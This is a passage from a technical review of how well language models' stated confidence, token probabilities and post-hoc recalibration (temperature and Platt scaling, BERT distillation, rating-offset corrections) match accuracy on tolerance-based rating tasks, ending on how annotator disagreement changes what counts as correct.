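Resampling did worse than verbalized confidence on the same 100-text subsets for all of the eight models except Ministral-8B. GPT-5-mini had the highest resampling error, although its ratings agreed best with the human ones. This would be expected if its answers barely change from run to run but often lie more than ε from the reference.

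P(True) had the highest T-ECE of the three signals tested on the full data for every open model except Ministral-8B. It may still rank answers usefully. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that P(True) ranked correct answers well in conversational question answering, but Wang and colleagues report no AUROC, so their results don't show whether it also does so for ratings.

Wang and colleagues describe what they call an alignment-calibration gap. GPT-5-mini has the best rank correlation (0.605) but a T-ECE of 0.466, while Qwen2.5-7B has a correlation of only 0.427 but a T-ECE of 0.180. However, the first T-ECE is for verbalized confidence and the second is for token probability, so the comparison changes both the model and the signal. With verbalized confidence for both, the two models have almost the same T-ECE, at 0.466 and 0.459. Across all eight models, rating performance and verbalized T-ECE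 are almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of about 0.12. There is therefore little sign that better raters have worse-calibrated confidence, though it doesn't seem to be better calibrated either.

### Why token probability has the lowest error

Token probability might win because it is informative, or merely because it is low on tasks where accuracy is low. The published scores allow a rough check. If every answer had the same confidence *c* and a share *b* of the answers were correct, then

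$$\text{T-ECE} = |c-b|, \qquad \text{Brier} = (c-b)^2 + b(1-b).$$

Subtracting the squared T-ECE from the Brier score leaves *b*(1 − *b*), which gives the accuracy and then the confidence. Real confidences vary from text to text, so the answers are only approximate. Assuming overconfidence, each of these cases has one plausible solution:

| Signal | Construct | T-ECE | Brier | Implied confidence | Implied accuracy |
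|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, verbalized | Offensiveness | 0.077 | 0.167 | 0.88 | 80% |
| GPT-5-mini, verbalized | Hate speech | 0.780 | 0.700 | 0.88 | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, token probability | Dominance | 0.149 | 0.260 | 0.54 | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, token probability | Argument quality | 0.397 | 0.245 | 0.49 | 10% |

Qwen2.5-7B's token probability appears to be near 0.5 on both tasks. It is only slightly lower on the task where the model is less accurate, although accuracy there is about a quarter of that on the other task. The token probability has an advantage over a confidence of 0.9 because the model is usually wrong, so 0.5 is closer to its accuracy.

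The lowest T-ECE for any model, signal and construct was 0.030, for DeepSeek-R1-7B's token probability on monetary policy stance. But that model's ratings were practically worthless, with a rank correlation of 0.010 with the human ratings. The Brier score was 0.247, about what a constant confidence of 0.5 would have achieved. Similarly, after Platt scaling, Qwen2.5-7B's token probability, P(True) and verbalized confidence had nearly equal Brier scores (0.211, 0.214 and 0.215).

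Summing the token probabilities of all ratings within ε would probably make the raw T-ECE worse. Nobody in this audit tried it, but resampling estimates much the same quantity. On the same subsets, Qwen2.5-7B had a T-ECE of 0.426 with resampling and 0.186 with token probability. Token probability therefore seems to have a low error only because it measures the probability of the exact rating instead of any rating within ε. It is still the better raw signal for these tasks, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to change ε.

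Token probability helps distinguish right from wrong answers on questions with fixed options. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, it did so on multiple-choice questions with an AUROC of 0.62–0.80, compared with 0.51–0.68 for confidence stated as a number. The two signals also overlapped little in an experiment reported in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), where token probabilities explained only 4.9% of the variance in verbalized confidence.

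The audit's ranking reversed in tests where language models judged other models' answers. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) asked a judge to pick the better answer in each of 490 pairs. The average calibration error across bins was 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports token probabilities above 0.999 when judges write their verdicts in a structured format. For three Qwen3.5 judges, the probabilities tended to be higher on wrong verdicts than on right ones (AUROC 0.32–0.49).

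The number of possible answers probably explains much of this difference. With two options, nearly all the probability can go to one letter. With 101 possible ratings, a model with high confidence that a text is polite still divides its probability among 70, 72, 75 and 78, so each gets a modest probability. Token probability can therefore look overconfident or cautious depending on how many nearly equivalent answers the scale allows.

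### Differences between constructs

The averages hide large differences between constructs:

| Construct | GPT-5-mini, verbalized: T-ECE | Correlation | Qwen2.5-7B, token probability: T-ECE | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | 0.077 | 0.670 | 0.249 | 0.484 |
| Monetary policy stance | 0.222 | 0.480 | 0.063 | 0.172 |
| Valence | 0.316 | 0.796 | 0.076 | 0.573 |
| Funniness | 0.329 | 0.370 | 0.228 | 0.145 |
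| Democratic Party | 0.376 | 0.794 | 0.129 | 0.558 |
| Romance | 0.388 | 0.879 | 0.116 | 0.753 |
| Republican Party | 0.418 | 0.775 | 0.157 | 0.466 |
| Formality | 0.431 | 0.746 | 0.183 | 0.445 |
| Mystery | 0.468 | 0.868 | 0.118 | 0.749 |
| Dominance | 0.624 | 0.273 | 0.149 | 0.182 |
| Arousal | 0.668 | 0.455 | 0.194 | 0.321 |
| Politeness | 0.690 | 0.423 | 0.119 | 0.385 |
| Argument quality | 0.736 | 0.320 | 0.397 | 0.113 |
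| Hate speech | 0.780 | 0.627 | 0.336 | 0.628 |

GPT-5-mini ranks texts about equally well by offensiveness and by hate speech, but its T-ECE is ten times higher on hate speech. By the rough calculation above, its confidence is the same on both tasks and only its accuracy differs.

The scale is the likely cause. The hate speech reference is a continuous score from a statistical model, in which supportive comments rank below neutral ones, and Wang and colleagues stretched it linearly to 0–100. A harmless comment can therefore have a reference well above zero, but the prompt defines low ratings as meaning the quality is absent, so a model that follows it would rate the same comment near zero. Such a shift doesn't affect rank correlation, but it can put a rating outside the tolerance. If this is right, part of what looks like overconfidence is a mismatch between the two scales, and a simple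 correction to the ratings would raise accuracy without changing the confidence.

A similar pattern appears when the outcome is binary. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) asked models to recommend items and checked whether the items existed in the catalogue. Across twelve combinations of model and catalogue, average confidence stayed between 67 and 86, while the share of recommended items that existed ranged from 39.0% to 99.4%. Whether a model was overconfident or underconfident depended mostly on the catalogue.

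Researchers often use confidence to discard doubtful labels, but doing so made the results worse in a study by Wang and colleagues. They had GPT-5-nano rate about 4,000 sentences from the minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, and regressed the resulting policy stance on inflation. The slope was 0.0855 with human labels and 0.0477 with the model's labels. Keeping only the sentences with confidence above 90 lowered the slope to 0.0261, and the share of variance explained fell from 64% to 40%.

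They attribute the damage to miscalibration, but a filter depends on how confidence ranks the sentences. Lowering every confidence by the same amount would improve calibration, yet a suitably lower threshold would then keep the same sentences. The damage must come from poor resolution, the smaller sample, or some other difference between high-confidence sentences and the rest. A comparison with a random subset of the same size would have helped distinguish these causes.

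### Guessing an age at death

When human ratings are the reference, it is unclear how much of a model's measured error comes from noise in the ratings. Michael and colleagues avoid this problem with *LifeEval*, a test in which the true probability is known. A typical question asks the model to predict the age at death of an American man who has lived to at least 25, and to state how certain it is that its answer is within 5 years of the truth. Sex, minimum age and tolerance (1, 5, 10 or 20 years) vary across questions.

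There is no particular man and so no outcome to check. US life tables supply the exact probability that the guess *ŷ* falls within ε years:

$$p = \sum_{i=\hat y-\varepsilon}^{\hat y+\varepsilon} S_i\,q_i,$$

where *S*ᵢ is the probability of surviving from the minimum age to age *i*, and *q*ᵢ is the probability that someone who reaches age *i* dies at that age. Comparing the stated confidence with *p* removes both the noise in the reference and the luck of individual outcomes.

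The 11 models guessed well. Their answers had an average probability of 48–55% of being correct, compared with 56.8% for the best possible answers. The models' stated confidence rose with the tolerance, but not by enough. It averaged 34.2% at a tolerance of 1 year, when the true probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% at 20 years, when the true probability was 92.0%.

Michael and colleagues measured how much each model's confidence responds to difficulty by regressing its overconfidence on question difficulty. A slope of 0 means that confidence falls as much as difficulty rises, and a slope of 1 means that confidence doesn't change with difficulty.

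| Model | ECE | Mean confidence | Mean true probability | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.025 | 53% | 54% | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.031 | 57% | 54% | 0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.040 | 53% | 54% | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o | 0.085 | 60% | 55% | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.185 | 72% | 54% | 0.87 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 0.267 | 80% | 53% | 1.00 |

Claude Haiku 3 gave about the same confidence whether its answer had to be within 1 year or 20 years of the correct one. GPT-4o was overconfident at narrow tolerances and underconfident at wide ones, so it looks nearly calibrated on average. The five models marketed as reasoning models were much better calibrated, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the other six.

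Some of that success may come from memory, because the life tables are public. A language model screened the answers and found clear use of specific table values in about 71% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of those from GPT-o3. But a model can take ε into account without reciting a table. Only one of Claude Sonnet 3.7's 751 answers clearly used table values, and its ECE was 0.037 on the 692 answers with no sign of the tables.

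The gap between this result and GPT-5-mini's T-ECE of 0.466 is large, though the models differ. The age question is easier in one important way, because a model that roughly knows the spread of ages at death in the population can work out its chance of being within 5 years. To do the same for a politeness rating, a model would have to know how far its own judgment tends to differ from the annotators' average and how those annotators used the scale.

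### How few values models use

Even when a model responds to ε, the response is hard to see in its stated confidence if it uses only a handful of values. In *LifeEval*, 91% of non-reasoning models' confidences and 61% of reasoning models' were multiples of 5%. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models on questions with one right answer and found that each used only 15 to 28 of the 101 available values. The three most common values made up more than 78% of each model's reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 in 68% of cases and was right in 79% of those. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Gemma 4 31B stated 100 for over 98% of its answers on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions.

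Clustering on a few confidence values matters more for tolerances than for quiz questions. If a model's rating errors have a standard deviation of 15, as in the earlier example, widening ε from 10 to 12 raises the chance of being correct from 50% to 58%. A model that mostly chooses among 85, 90 and 95 will rarely report either figure.

Coarse values also make it hard to set a threshold for rejecting predictions. Merdjanovska and colleagues had Qwen3-32B label film reviews as positive or negative, and it used only eight distinct confidences, with more than half of them exactly 95%. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of predictions gave an accuracy of 97.9%. Reaching 98% required the next available threshold, which rejected 39.7%. They then replaced each stated percentage with an average over all the digits the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities. This turned 8 values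 into at least 630, and reaching 98% accuracy then required rejecting only 28.1% of predictions. But across four datasets, the change only slightly improved how well confidence separated correct answers from incorrect ones (AUROC rose from 0.661 to 0.670) and barely affected calibration (ECE fell from 0.235 to 0.234).

Changing the confidence scale may help a little. Dai and Wang compared two scales on seven models, and all seven separated right from wrong answers slightly better when stating confidence from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 100.

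### Models released since summer 2026

The models in the 14-construct audit are now several generations old, and most evidence on newer ones comes from questions with one right answer. Verbalized confidence seems to have improved for some of them. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models on question answering, with the relevant evidence either easy to find or buried among other material. When the evidence was easy to find, Claude Fable 5 gave 97 answers a confidence of 90 or more. Its mean confidence on those answers was 94.5%, and 94.8% of them were right. Of its 20 answers with confidence in the 80s, only 65% were right. GPT-5.6 Sol put almost all its answers at 90 or above, so it left most of the confidence scale unused, as older models did.

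Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested much harder questions in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*. They had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra select open conjectures in geometric analysis for which it estimated at least a 50% chance of settling the problem. On the 87 conjectures that survived an audit, its estimates predicted success with an AUROC of 0.714, which is respectable given that the selection had already excluded the problems with the lowest estimates.

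*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that token probabilities are no longer always preferable to verbalized confidence for judging text quality, which is closer to a rating task. A method based on verbalized confidence improved calibration on three benchmarks. Proprietary models released after 2025 kept their accuracy when they used it, while older models lost some.

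*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) is the one recent test with an explicit numeric tolerance, and it is tiny. It gave six models three short exam answers by writers aged 17, 28 and 45, chosen because the youngest wrote the most formally. When the models matched the answers to the three ages, Claude Fable 5 placed the 17-year-old correctly in 33 of 36 trials. When they estimated that writer's age without options, and an answer within 3 years counted as correct, Claude Fable 5 was right 26% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 17%, and Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 never. The rule was lenient in one respect, because it also accepted any range that included 17, however wide.

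Lee reports calibration only for the matching task. GPT-5.6 Sol's mean confidence of 64% nearly matched its accuracy of 63%, while DeepSeek V4's mean confidence was 88% and its accuracy was 23%, which is below chance. For five of the six models, answers given with higher confidence were no more likely to be right. The task used three deliberately misleading texts, so its results can't give a general error rate. But the texts resemble the hard cases in a rating task, where a model interprets a text's surface features the same way every time and its confidence reflects how strongly those features suggest an answer.

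## Correcting confidence after the fact on tolerance tasks

The raw signals in the 14-construct audit were nearly always too high. Post-hoc calibration can remove such a consistent error if a researcher has human ratings for some of the texts. The researcher labels each model rating 1 if it lies within ε of the human rating and 0 otherwise, then fits temperature scaling or Platt scaling to these labels. Both methods can be used unchanged, but they give very different results when the share of correct answers is far below half, as it often is on tolerance tasks.

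### Temperature scaling below 50% accuracy

Suppose a model attaches a confidence of 0.9 to every rating and 20% of the ratings are within tolerance. Temperature scaling cannot bring 0.9 below 0.5, so the best fit is the largest *T* the software allows. A *T* of 100 gives a confidence of 0.505, with an ECE of about 0.30 and a Brier score of 0.3² + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.25. Platt scaling can turn every confidence into 0.2, using an intercept of ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39 and a slope of zero. This reduces the ECE to zero and the Brier score to 0.16.

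*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* proves the general version. If every raw confidence is above 0.5 and the accuracy *a* is below 0.5, then for every temperature

$$\text{ECE} > 0.5 - a.$$

The proof is that dividing positive log-odds by *T* leaves them positive, so the mean confidence stays above 0.5. ECE is always at least the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. In the accompanying experiments, the temperature reached its limit of 100 for eight of 22 combinations of model and question set. One was Gemma3-1B on a set of school science questions, of which it got 25.5% right. Its ECE was 0.687 before correction, 0.262 after temperature scaling and 0.030 after Platt scaling.

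Wang and colleagues ran both methods on nine of their constructs. The table gives T-ECE followed by the Brier score:

| Model and signal | Raw | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, verbalized | 0.403 / 0.376 | 0.251 / 0.258 | 0.023 / 0.161 |
| GPT-5-mini, verbalized | 0.533 / 0.485 | 0.256 / 0.249 | 0.031 / 0.157 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, verbalized | 0.431 / 0.419 | 0.212 / 0.251 | 0.024 / 0.193 |
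| Ministral-8B, verbalized | 0.542 / 0.504 | 0.339 / 0.251 | 0.038 / 0.133 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, token probability | 0.194 / 0.261 | 0.183 / 0.250 | 0.032 / 0.211 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, token probability | 0.219 / 0.231 | 0.156 / 0.220 | 0.028 / 0.170 |

In 15 of the 16 combinations of model and signal tested, the Brier score after temperature scaling was between 0.247 and 0.258, about the same as always predicting 0.5. The exception is DeepSeek-R1-7B's token probability, probably because many of its values start below 0.5, where a temperature under 1 can push them lower.

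### Does Platt scaling destroy information?

Wang and colleagues nevertheless prefer temperature scaling because, in their view, it keeps the ranking of the answers and so keeps the confidences useful. They observe that after Platt scaling, a model's confidences end up in a narrow band around the base rate, which they call resolution collapse. If all the confidences are roughly 0.2, a researcher can't easily tell which ratings are reliable enough to keep and which to recheck, and ECE doesn't detect this problem.

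Other researchers have also found this collapse. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (2024) calls it "bucket collapse". In that study, Platt scaling lowered the average ECE from 0.32 to 0.03, but many of the rescaled signals predicted correctness no better than the base rate. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) tested 14 models on repairing and revising code. For 11 of them, Platt scaling put all of the model's average token probabilities into a single bin on one measure of success.

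But the conclusion doesn't follow, and the Brier scores are evidence against it. Platt scaling has a lower Brier score than temperature scaling in all 16 rows of Wang and colleagues' table of averages, although they write that it leaves "disproportionately high Brier scores". Platt scaling with a positive slope also keeps answers in the same order of confidence, so it cannot make a signal worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

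Recalibrated confidences can fall in a narrow band and still keep every difference the data support. Suppose half of a model's ratings have confidence 0.95 and are within tolerance 25% of the time, while the other half have confidence 0.85 and are within tolerance 15% of the time. Platt scaling maps the two confidences to 0.25 and 0.15, which gives a Brier score of 0.1575, slightly better than the 0.16 of a constant 0.2. Temperature scaling also brings the confidences close together, but it moves them toward 0.5, far above the overall rate of 20%, and scores 0.25.

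The published figures allow an estimate of how much information GPT-5-nano's stated confidence contained before rescaling. When temperature scaling moves every confidence to 0.5, the remaining T-ECE is the distance between 0.5 and the accuracy. For GPT-5-nano's politeness ratings that distance is 0.097, so (assuming overconfidence) about 40% were within tolerance, and a constant forecast of 0.40 would have a Brier score of 0.241. Platt scaling scored 0.237. On formality, the corresponding constant would score 0.227, compared with 0.220 for Platt scaling, and on hate speech the scores are 0.062 and 0.064. GPT-5-nano's stated confidence therefore contained almost no information about which of its ratings were close to the human ones, and rescaling could not have added any.

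The *Code* paper's remedy for collapse is to report a skill score, 1 − Brier/[*b*(1 − *b*)], where *b* is the base rate. The score is zero for a constant forecast of *b* and about 0.02 for the politeness ratings. Reporting it seems better than switching to temperature scaling. A researcher can tell from confidences between 0.05 and 0.09 on hate speech that most of the ratings are outside the tolerance and that filtering them won't help, but couldn't tell either from confidences near 0.5.

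Low calibration error doesn't make a model safe to use unsupervised. *Provable Limits* used 200 labelled questions per task to look for a confidence threshold above which, with 95% assurance, the error rate was at most 20%. After Platt scaling, only three of the 22 combinations had such a threshold, and none had one for an error rate of 10%.

### New texts and new tolerances

All of this assumes that the calibrators were tested on different texts from those they were fitted on. Wang and colleagues fitted each calibrator on a "dedicated" sample of 1,000 texts per construct, but they don't say which texts they scored it on. The figure of 1,000 can't be right for monetary policy, since that dataset supplied only 422 sentences to the audit.

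The results suggest some separation between the data used to fit the calibrators and the data used to score them. Isotonic regression sets each of its steps to the share of correct answers among the training examples on that step, so its ECE on its own training data is exactly zero. The reported averages run from 0.020 to 0.047, so the scored texts must have included some that were not used to fit the calibrator. On monetary policy, Platt scaling had Brier scores as high as 0.287, worse than always predicting 0.5, which also suggests that it was scored on new sentences. The paper still leaves a gap here that would be easy to close. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) divides its labelled answers into ten parts and corrects each part with a function fitted on the other nine.

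Monetary policy is also the only construct where temperature scaling often had a better Brier score than Platt scaling. GPT-5-mini scored 0.229 with temperature scaling and 0.232 with Platt scaling, and the gap was larger for several of the small models. Accuracy on this construct was close to half, so a confidence of 0.5 was a good guess, and Platt scaling's two parameters are harder to fit on a small sample than temperature scaling's one.

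A shift in the base rate is a more serious danger for Platt scaling, because its intercept depends on the base rate of the texts used for fitting. If a correction is fitted where 20% of answers are correct and applied where 60% are, it outputs about 0.2, for a Brier score of 0.40. Temperature scaling outputs about 0.5 and scores 0.25. The code-revision experiments fit this pattern. On two tasks, replacing Platt scaling with temperature scaling raised the ECE by up to 0.19. On the third, where the training examples came from a different collection and differed visibly from the test examples, temperature scaling often had the lower ECE, such as 0.09 for CodeLlama-70B, compared with 0.21 for Platt scaling.

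In tolerance tasks, changing the tolerance or the construct can easily cause such a shift. In the running example of a model whose errors have a standard deviation of 15, accuracy is 50% at ε = 10 and 82% at ε = 20, so a correction fitted at one tolerance is wrong at the other. Accuracy also differs between constructs. By the estimate above, GPT-5-nano was within tolerance on about 40% of politeness ratings and 7% of hate speech ratings. The correction therefore has to be fitted separately for each combination of model, construct and tolerance.

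### Distillation into a small classifier

Wang and colleagues propose an alternative that uses no human labels for training. They transfer GPT-5-nano's ratings and stated confidence to BERT, a much smaller language model from 2018 that researchers often adapt to classify text. It works in four steps:

1. GPT-5-nano rates each text from 0 to 100 and states its confidence.
2. The rating becomes a class, one of 11 for monetary policy and one of 10 for the other constructs. That class gets a probability equal to the stated confidence, and the remaining classes share the rest. A rating of 62 with 80% confidence puts 0.80 on its class and, if the shares are equal, 0.022 on each of the other nine.
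3. BERT trains on these soft labels for 30 passes through the data, with 80% of the texts for training and 20% for validation. Training minimizes the divergence between BERT's class probabilities and the soft labels, and takes about half an hour per dataset on one graphics card.
4. BERT's class probabilities then serve as the confidence.

This probably helps because BERT copies GPT-5-nano imperfectly; a perfect copy would be just as overconfident. Suppose that GPT-5-nano puts half of a group of similar texts in the 60s and half in the 70s, always with 80% confidence. If BERT can't tell the two halves apart, its best prediction is the average of the soft labels, about 0.41 on each of the two classes. BERT's confidence is lower because GPT-5-nano's ratings are hard to predict, which may have little to do with how far they are from human ratings.

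The soft labels also don't match the tolerance well. The stated confidence covers a window of about 20 points, but step 2 assigns all of it to one class about 10 points wide. A neighbouring class, which may well be within tolerance, gets no more probability than the class at the far end of the scale.

Averaged over nine constructs, ECE fell from 0.403 to 0.228 and the Brier score from 0.376 to 0.248. These are the constructs on which Wang and colleagues tested post-hoc calibration of GPT-5-nano, so the methods can go side by side (ECE / Brier):

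| Construct | Raw | Temperature scaling | BERT | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument quality | 0.530 / 0.356 | 0.441 / 0.236 | 0.374 / 0.208 | 0.006 / 0.034 |
| Arousal | 0.488 / 0.378 | 0.378 / 0.225 | 0.330 / 0.234 | 0.000 / 0.063 |
| Dominance | 0.446 / 0.349 | 0.327 / 0.226 | 0.222 / 0.172 | 0.007 / 0.102 |
| Valence | 0.236 / 0.327 | 0.129 / 0.308 | 0.117 / 0.235 | 0.057 / 0.249 |
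| Monetary policy stance | 0.248 / 0.351 | 0.169 / 0.328 | 0.136 / 0.265 | 0.083 / 0.246 |
| Formality | 0.384 / 0.377 | 0.153 / 0.245 | 0.175 / 0.260 | 0.010 / 0.220 |
| Hate speech | 0.659 / 0.539 | 0.434 / 0.252 | 0.468 / 0.363 | 0.021 / 0.064 |
| Funniness | 0.270 / 0.320 | 0.130 / 0.248 | 0.128 / 0.248 | 0.008 / 0.233 |
| Politeness | 0.365 / 0.391 | 0.097 / 0.250 | 0.106 / 0.249 | 0.013 / 0.237 |
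| Average | 0.403 / 0.376 | 0.251 / 0.258 | 0.228 / 0.248 | 0.023 / 0.161 |

BERT does about as well as temperature scaling. Platt scaling has a lower ECE on all nine constructs and a lower Brier score on eight. The comparison is rough because BERT's figures refer to its own answers, for which Wang and colleagues give no accuracy or rank correlation. BERT could give worse answers than GPT-5-nano and still have better-calibrated confidence.

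Platt scaling's advantage depends on having human labels, though it may not need many. Most of the gain comes from learning the base rate, and estimating a base rate of 20% from 100 labelled texts adds only about 0.0016 to the expected Brier score. A researcher with no labels could not tell whether the distillation had worked. Distillation makes most sense where labels cannot be obtained, or where BERT's low running cost matters more than the quality of its confidence.

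The paper's text and tables differ in several places. The text gives the average ECE before distillation as 0.408, while the table has 0.403. The text also says the Brier score worsened on monetary policy, but in the table it improved from 0.351 to 0.265. The "9 datasets" in the averages are nine constructs from seven datasets. These discrepancies don't change the ranking of the methods, but the claim about Platt scaling's Brier scores does.

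### Correcting the rating itself

Platt scaling can make a confidence of 0.2 accurate, but the ratings are still wrong 80% of the time. They are often better than that error rate suggests, because a model can rank texts in nearly the same order as people do but use the scale differently. In that case, a simple correction to the ratings helps more than any correction to the confidence.

In *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, Lin (2026) combined 11 open models with various prompts, answer formats and scoring rules to make 880 automatic raters, and had each one rate 189 interviews for depression on a scale from 0 to 24. The participants had filled in the same questionnaire themselves, and 30% of them scored 10 or more, the usual threshold for further assessment. In their typical set-ups, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B ranked the participants almost equally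 well, with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.80, but Qwen would flag 24 out of 100 such people and Mistral 80. These counts differed because the two raters overrated the participants by different amounts on average. Near the middle of the range, each extra point of average overrating added 13 flagged people per 100.

Such an offset does great damage under a tolerance. If a model's errors are normal with mean *d* and standard deviation *s*, then

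$$P(|\hat y - y| \le \varepsilon) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon-d}{s}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{-\varepsilon-d}{s}\right).$$

With *d* = 20, *s* = 10 and ε = 10, only 16% of ratings are within tolerance. Subtracting 20 from every rating raises this to 68%. If the model had been stating a confidence of 0.7, this correction alone would remove nearly all of its overconfidence. Forty labelled texts would give an estimate of the offset with a standard error of 1.6 points. It makes sense to correct the ratings before fitting the confidence, because a calibrator fitted to the old ratings would give confidence far too low for the corrected ones.

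The hate speech results in the audit looked like a mismatch of scales, and *Rating the Raters* (2026) provides some independent support for this. It placed language models on a hate speech scale calibrated with human ratings and estimated each model's severity, a constant shift in its ratings. All the models fell on the same side of the median human rater.

Correcting a model's ratings sometimes requires stretching or compressing the scale as well as shifting it by a constant. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a model and a human rated the readability of code before and after an automatic clean-up. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.77, but the improvement was 2.8 times larger in the model's ratings. The exact factor is unreliable because the comparison used only one human and 20 pairs of programs.

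Linear regression of the human ratings on the model's ratings shifts and rescales the model's ratings. Quantile matching instead replaces each model rating with the human rating of the same rank, so the model's 80th percentile becomes the human 80th percentile. In *Quantiles, Not Points*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) compared 17 such corrections for four models on five datasets of 1-to-5 ratings, and tested them on a held-out 30% of the data. Fourteen improved on the raw ratings by a statistically significant margin. The median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.494 both before and after correction, which confirms that the corrections changed the scale but not the order.

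Quantile matching did best overall in that comparison, which rewarded reproducing the spread of human ratings, but it is a poor choice for a tolerance task. If human ratings have a standard deviation of 25, the model's ratings correlate with them at 0.5, and both are normally distributed, then the errors after quantile matching also have a standard deviation of 25. Only 31% of the model's ratings fall within 10 points of the human rating, the same share as always answering the human average. Linear regression, which pulls uncertain ratings toward the human average, puts 36% within 10 points.

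That pull causes a problem when someone has to act on a cutoff. Lin tried five corrections, each fitted on 40 labelled participants and tested on the rest. Setting each rater's threshold to flag the same share as in the labelled sample raised accuracy from 61% to 75% and cut the chance that two raters disagreed about a participant from 40% to 20%. Linear regression reduced disagreement further, to 16%, but the median rater then flagged only 42% of the people who had screened positive, because few of the compressed ratings reached the threshold.

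These methods cannot remove the remaining disagreement. Even when all raters flagged the same number of people, two of them decided differently about 18% of participants, because they ranked the participants differently.

Corrections to the scale can also fail on new data. Lin took the offsets from the first set of interviews and subtracted them from ratings of 86 new ones, in which software had replaced the human operator behind the virtual interviewer. The share of participants flagged by the median rater dropped from 51% to 23%, below the 34% who had screened positive. Thresholds carried over from the first set did better, flagging 37%. All the models were open, had at most 21 billion parameters and answered without reasoning first, so current frontier models may have smaller offsets. Lin added the recalibration analyses after seeing the main results.

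### What happened to the Federal Reserve regression

Errors in the ratings and in the confidence both carry over into any analysis that uses them. In the Federal Reserve regression described earlier, the slope fell from 0.0855 with human labels to 0.0477 with GPT-5-nano's labels and 0.0261 after filtering by confidence. All three slopes were statistically significant, with *t*-statistics of 9.1, 7.8 and 4.8, so a researcher could not have told from the output that the effect had shrunk by two thirds.

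How Wang and colleagues computed the policy stance helps explain the shrinkage. For each date, they subtracted the number of dovish sentences (rated below 50) from the number of hawkish ones (rated above 50) and divided by the total. An error matters here when it moves a sentence across 50, and such errors pull the stance toward zero, whereas random noise in a continuous outcome leaves the slope unbiased on average. If there were no neutral sentences and the model put the same fraction *m* of hawkish and dovish sentences on the wrong side of 50 on every date, the slope would shrink by a factor of 1 − 2*m*. The model's slope corresponds to an *m* of 22%.

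The slope after filtering would require an error rate of 35%. If confidence were uninformative, filtering by it would have left the error rate at 22% and the slope near 0.048, apart from sampling noise. So the most confident labels were either worse than average or came from a different kind of sentence, for example blunt statements about the economy instead of hedged ones about policy. Each regression uses only 37 sets of minutes, so chance may also have contributed.

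Correcting the ratings might have repaired the slope. If GPT-5-nano's neutral point is 55, moving the cutoff there would correct the classification of some sentences. A researcher could also estimate *m* from a sample of sentences labeled by people, then divide the slope by 1 − 2*m*. That requires enough labels to estimate *m* precisely, and at some point the labels are enough to estimate the slope without the model. When Lin estimated the share of participants who would screen positive, 40 questionnaires alone gave intervals almost as narrow as the same questionnaires combined with the models' ratings.

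## What counts as correct when annotators disagree

A tolerance helps when annotators give a comment slightly different ratings, but not when some label it hateful and others don't, because an answer either matches a label or doesn't. Such splits are common. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) studied 9,553 bullying comments from Instagram that five annotators had each graded for severity. All five chose the same grade for only 4.1% of the comments, and the published counts imply that the winning grade got 62% of the votes on average. Another 1,757 comments had no winning grade.

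### Three correctness rules

The usual choice is the majority rule, which counts an answer as correct if it matches the label most annotators chose. Many datasets publish only this label.

The random-annotator rule instead draws one annotator for each item and counts the answer as correct if it matches that person's label. An answer's chance of being correct is the share of annotators who agree with it.

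Distribution matching compares the model's probability for each label with the share of annotators who chose it, without treating any one label as correct. Any measure of distance between two distributions can serve as the score.

Suppose that for each of 100 comments, 70% of annotators say "hateful" and 30% disagree. One model answers "hateful" with confidence 0.7 every time, and another gives the same answers with confidence 1.

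| Rule | Score | Model that says 70% | Model that says 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | ECE | 0.30 | 0 |
| Random annotator | ECE | 0 | 0.30 |
| Whole distribution | Gap between predicted and actual share | 0 | 0.30 |

All 100 answers are correct under the majority rule, so a confidence of 0.7 is 0.3 too low. Under the random-annotator rule, 70% are correct on average, so a confidence of 0.7 matches the accuracy.

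The prompt therefore has to state the rule for what counts as correct, just as it has to state the tolerance ε on a numeric task. If 70% of annotators would choose a label, the right answer is 70% when the question is what share of annotators would agree with it, and nearly 100% when the question is how likely it is that most of them would. The question "How confident are you that this label is correct?" could mean either.

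### Why a perfect model of human judgement looks miscalibrated

In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) start from the requirement that a model count as perfectly calibrated if its probabilities match the annotators' shares on every item. They show that scoring against the majority label violates this requirement. Such a model always gives its highest probability to the majority label, so its accuracy is 100%, but its average confidence is below 100% whenever annotators disagree. ECE counts the difference as miscalibration, and the model could remove it only by giving probabilities that don't match the annotators' shares.

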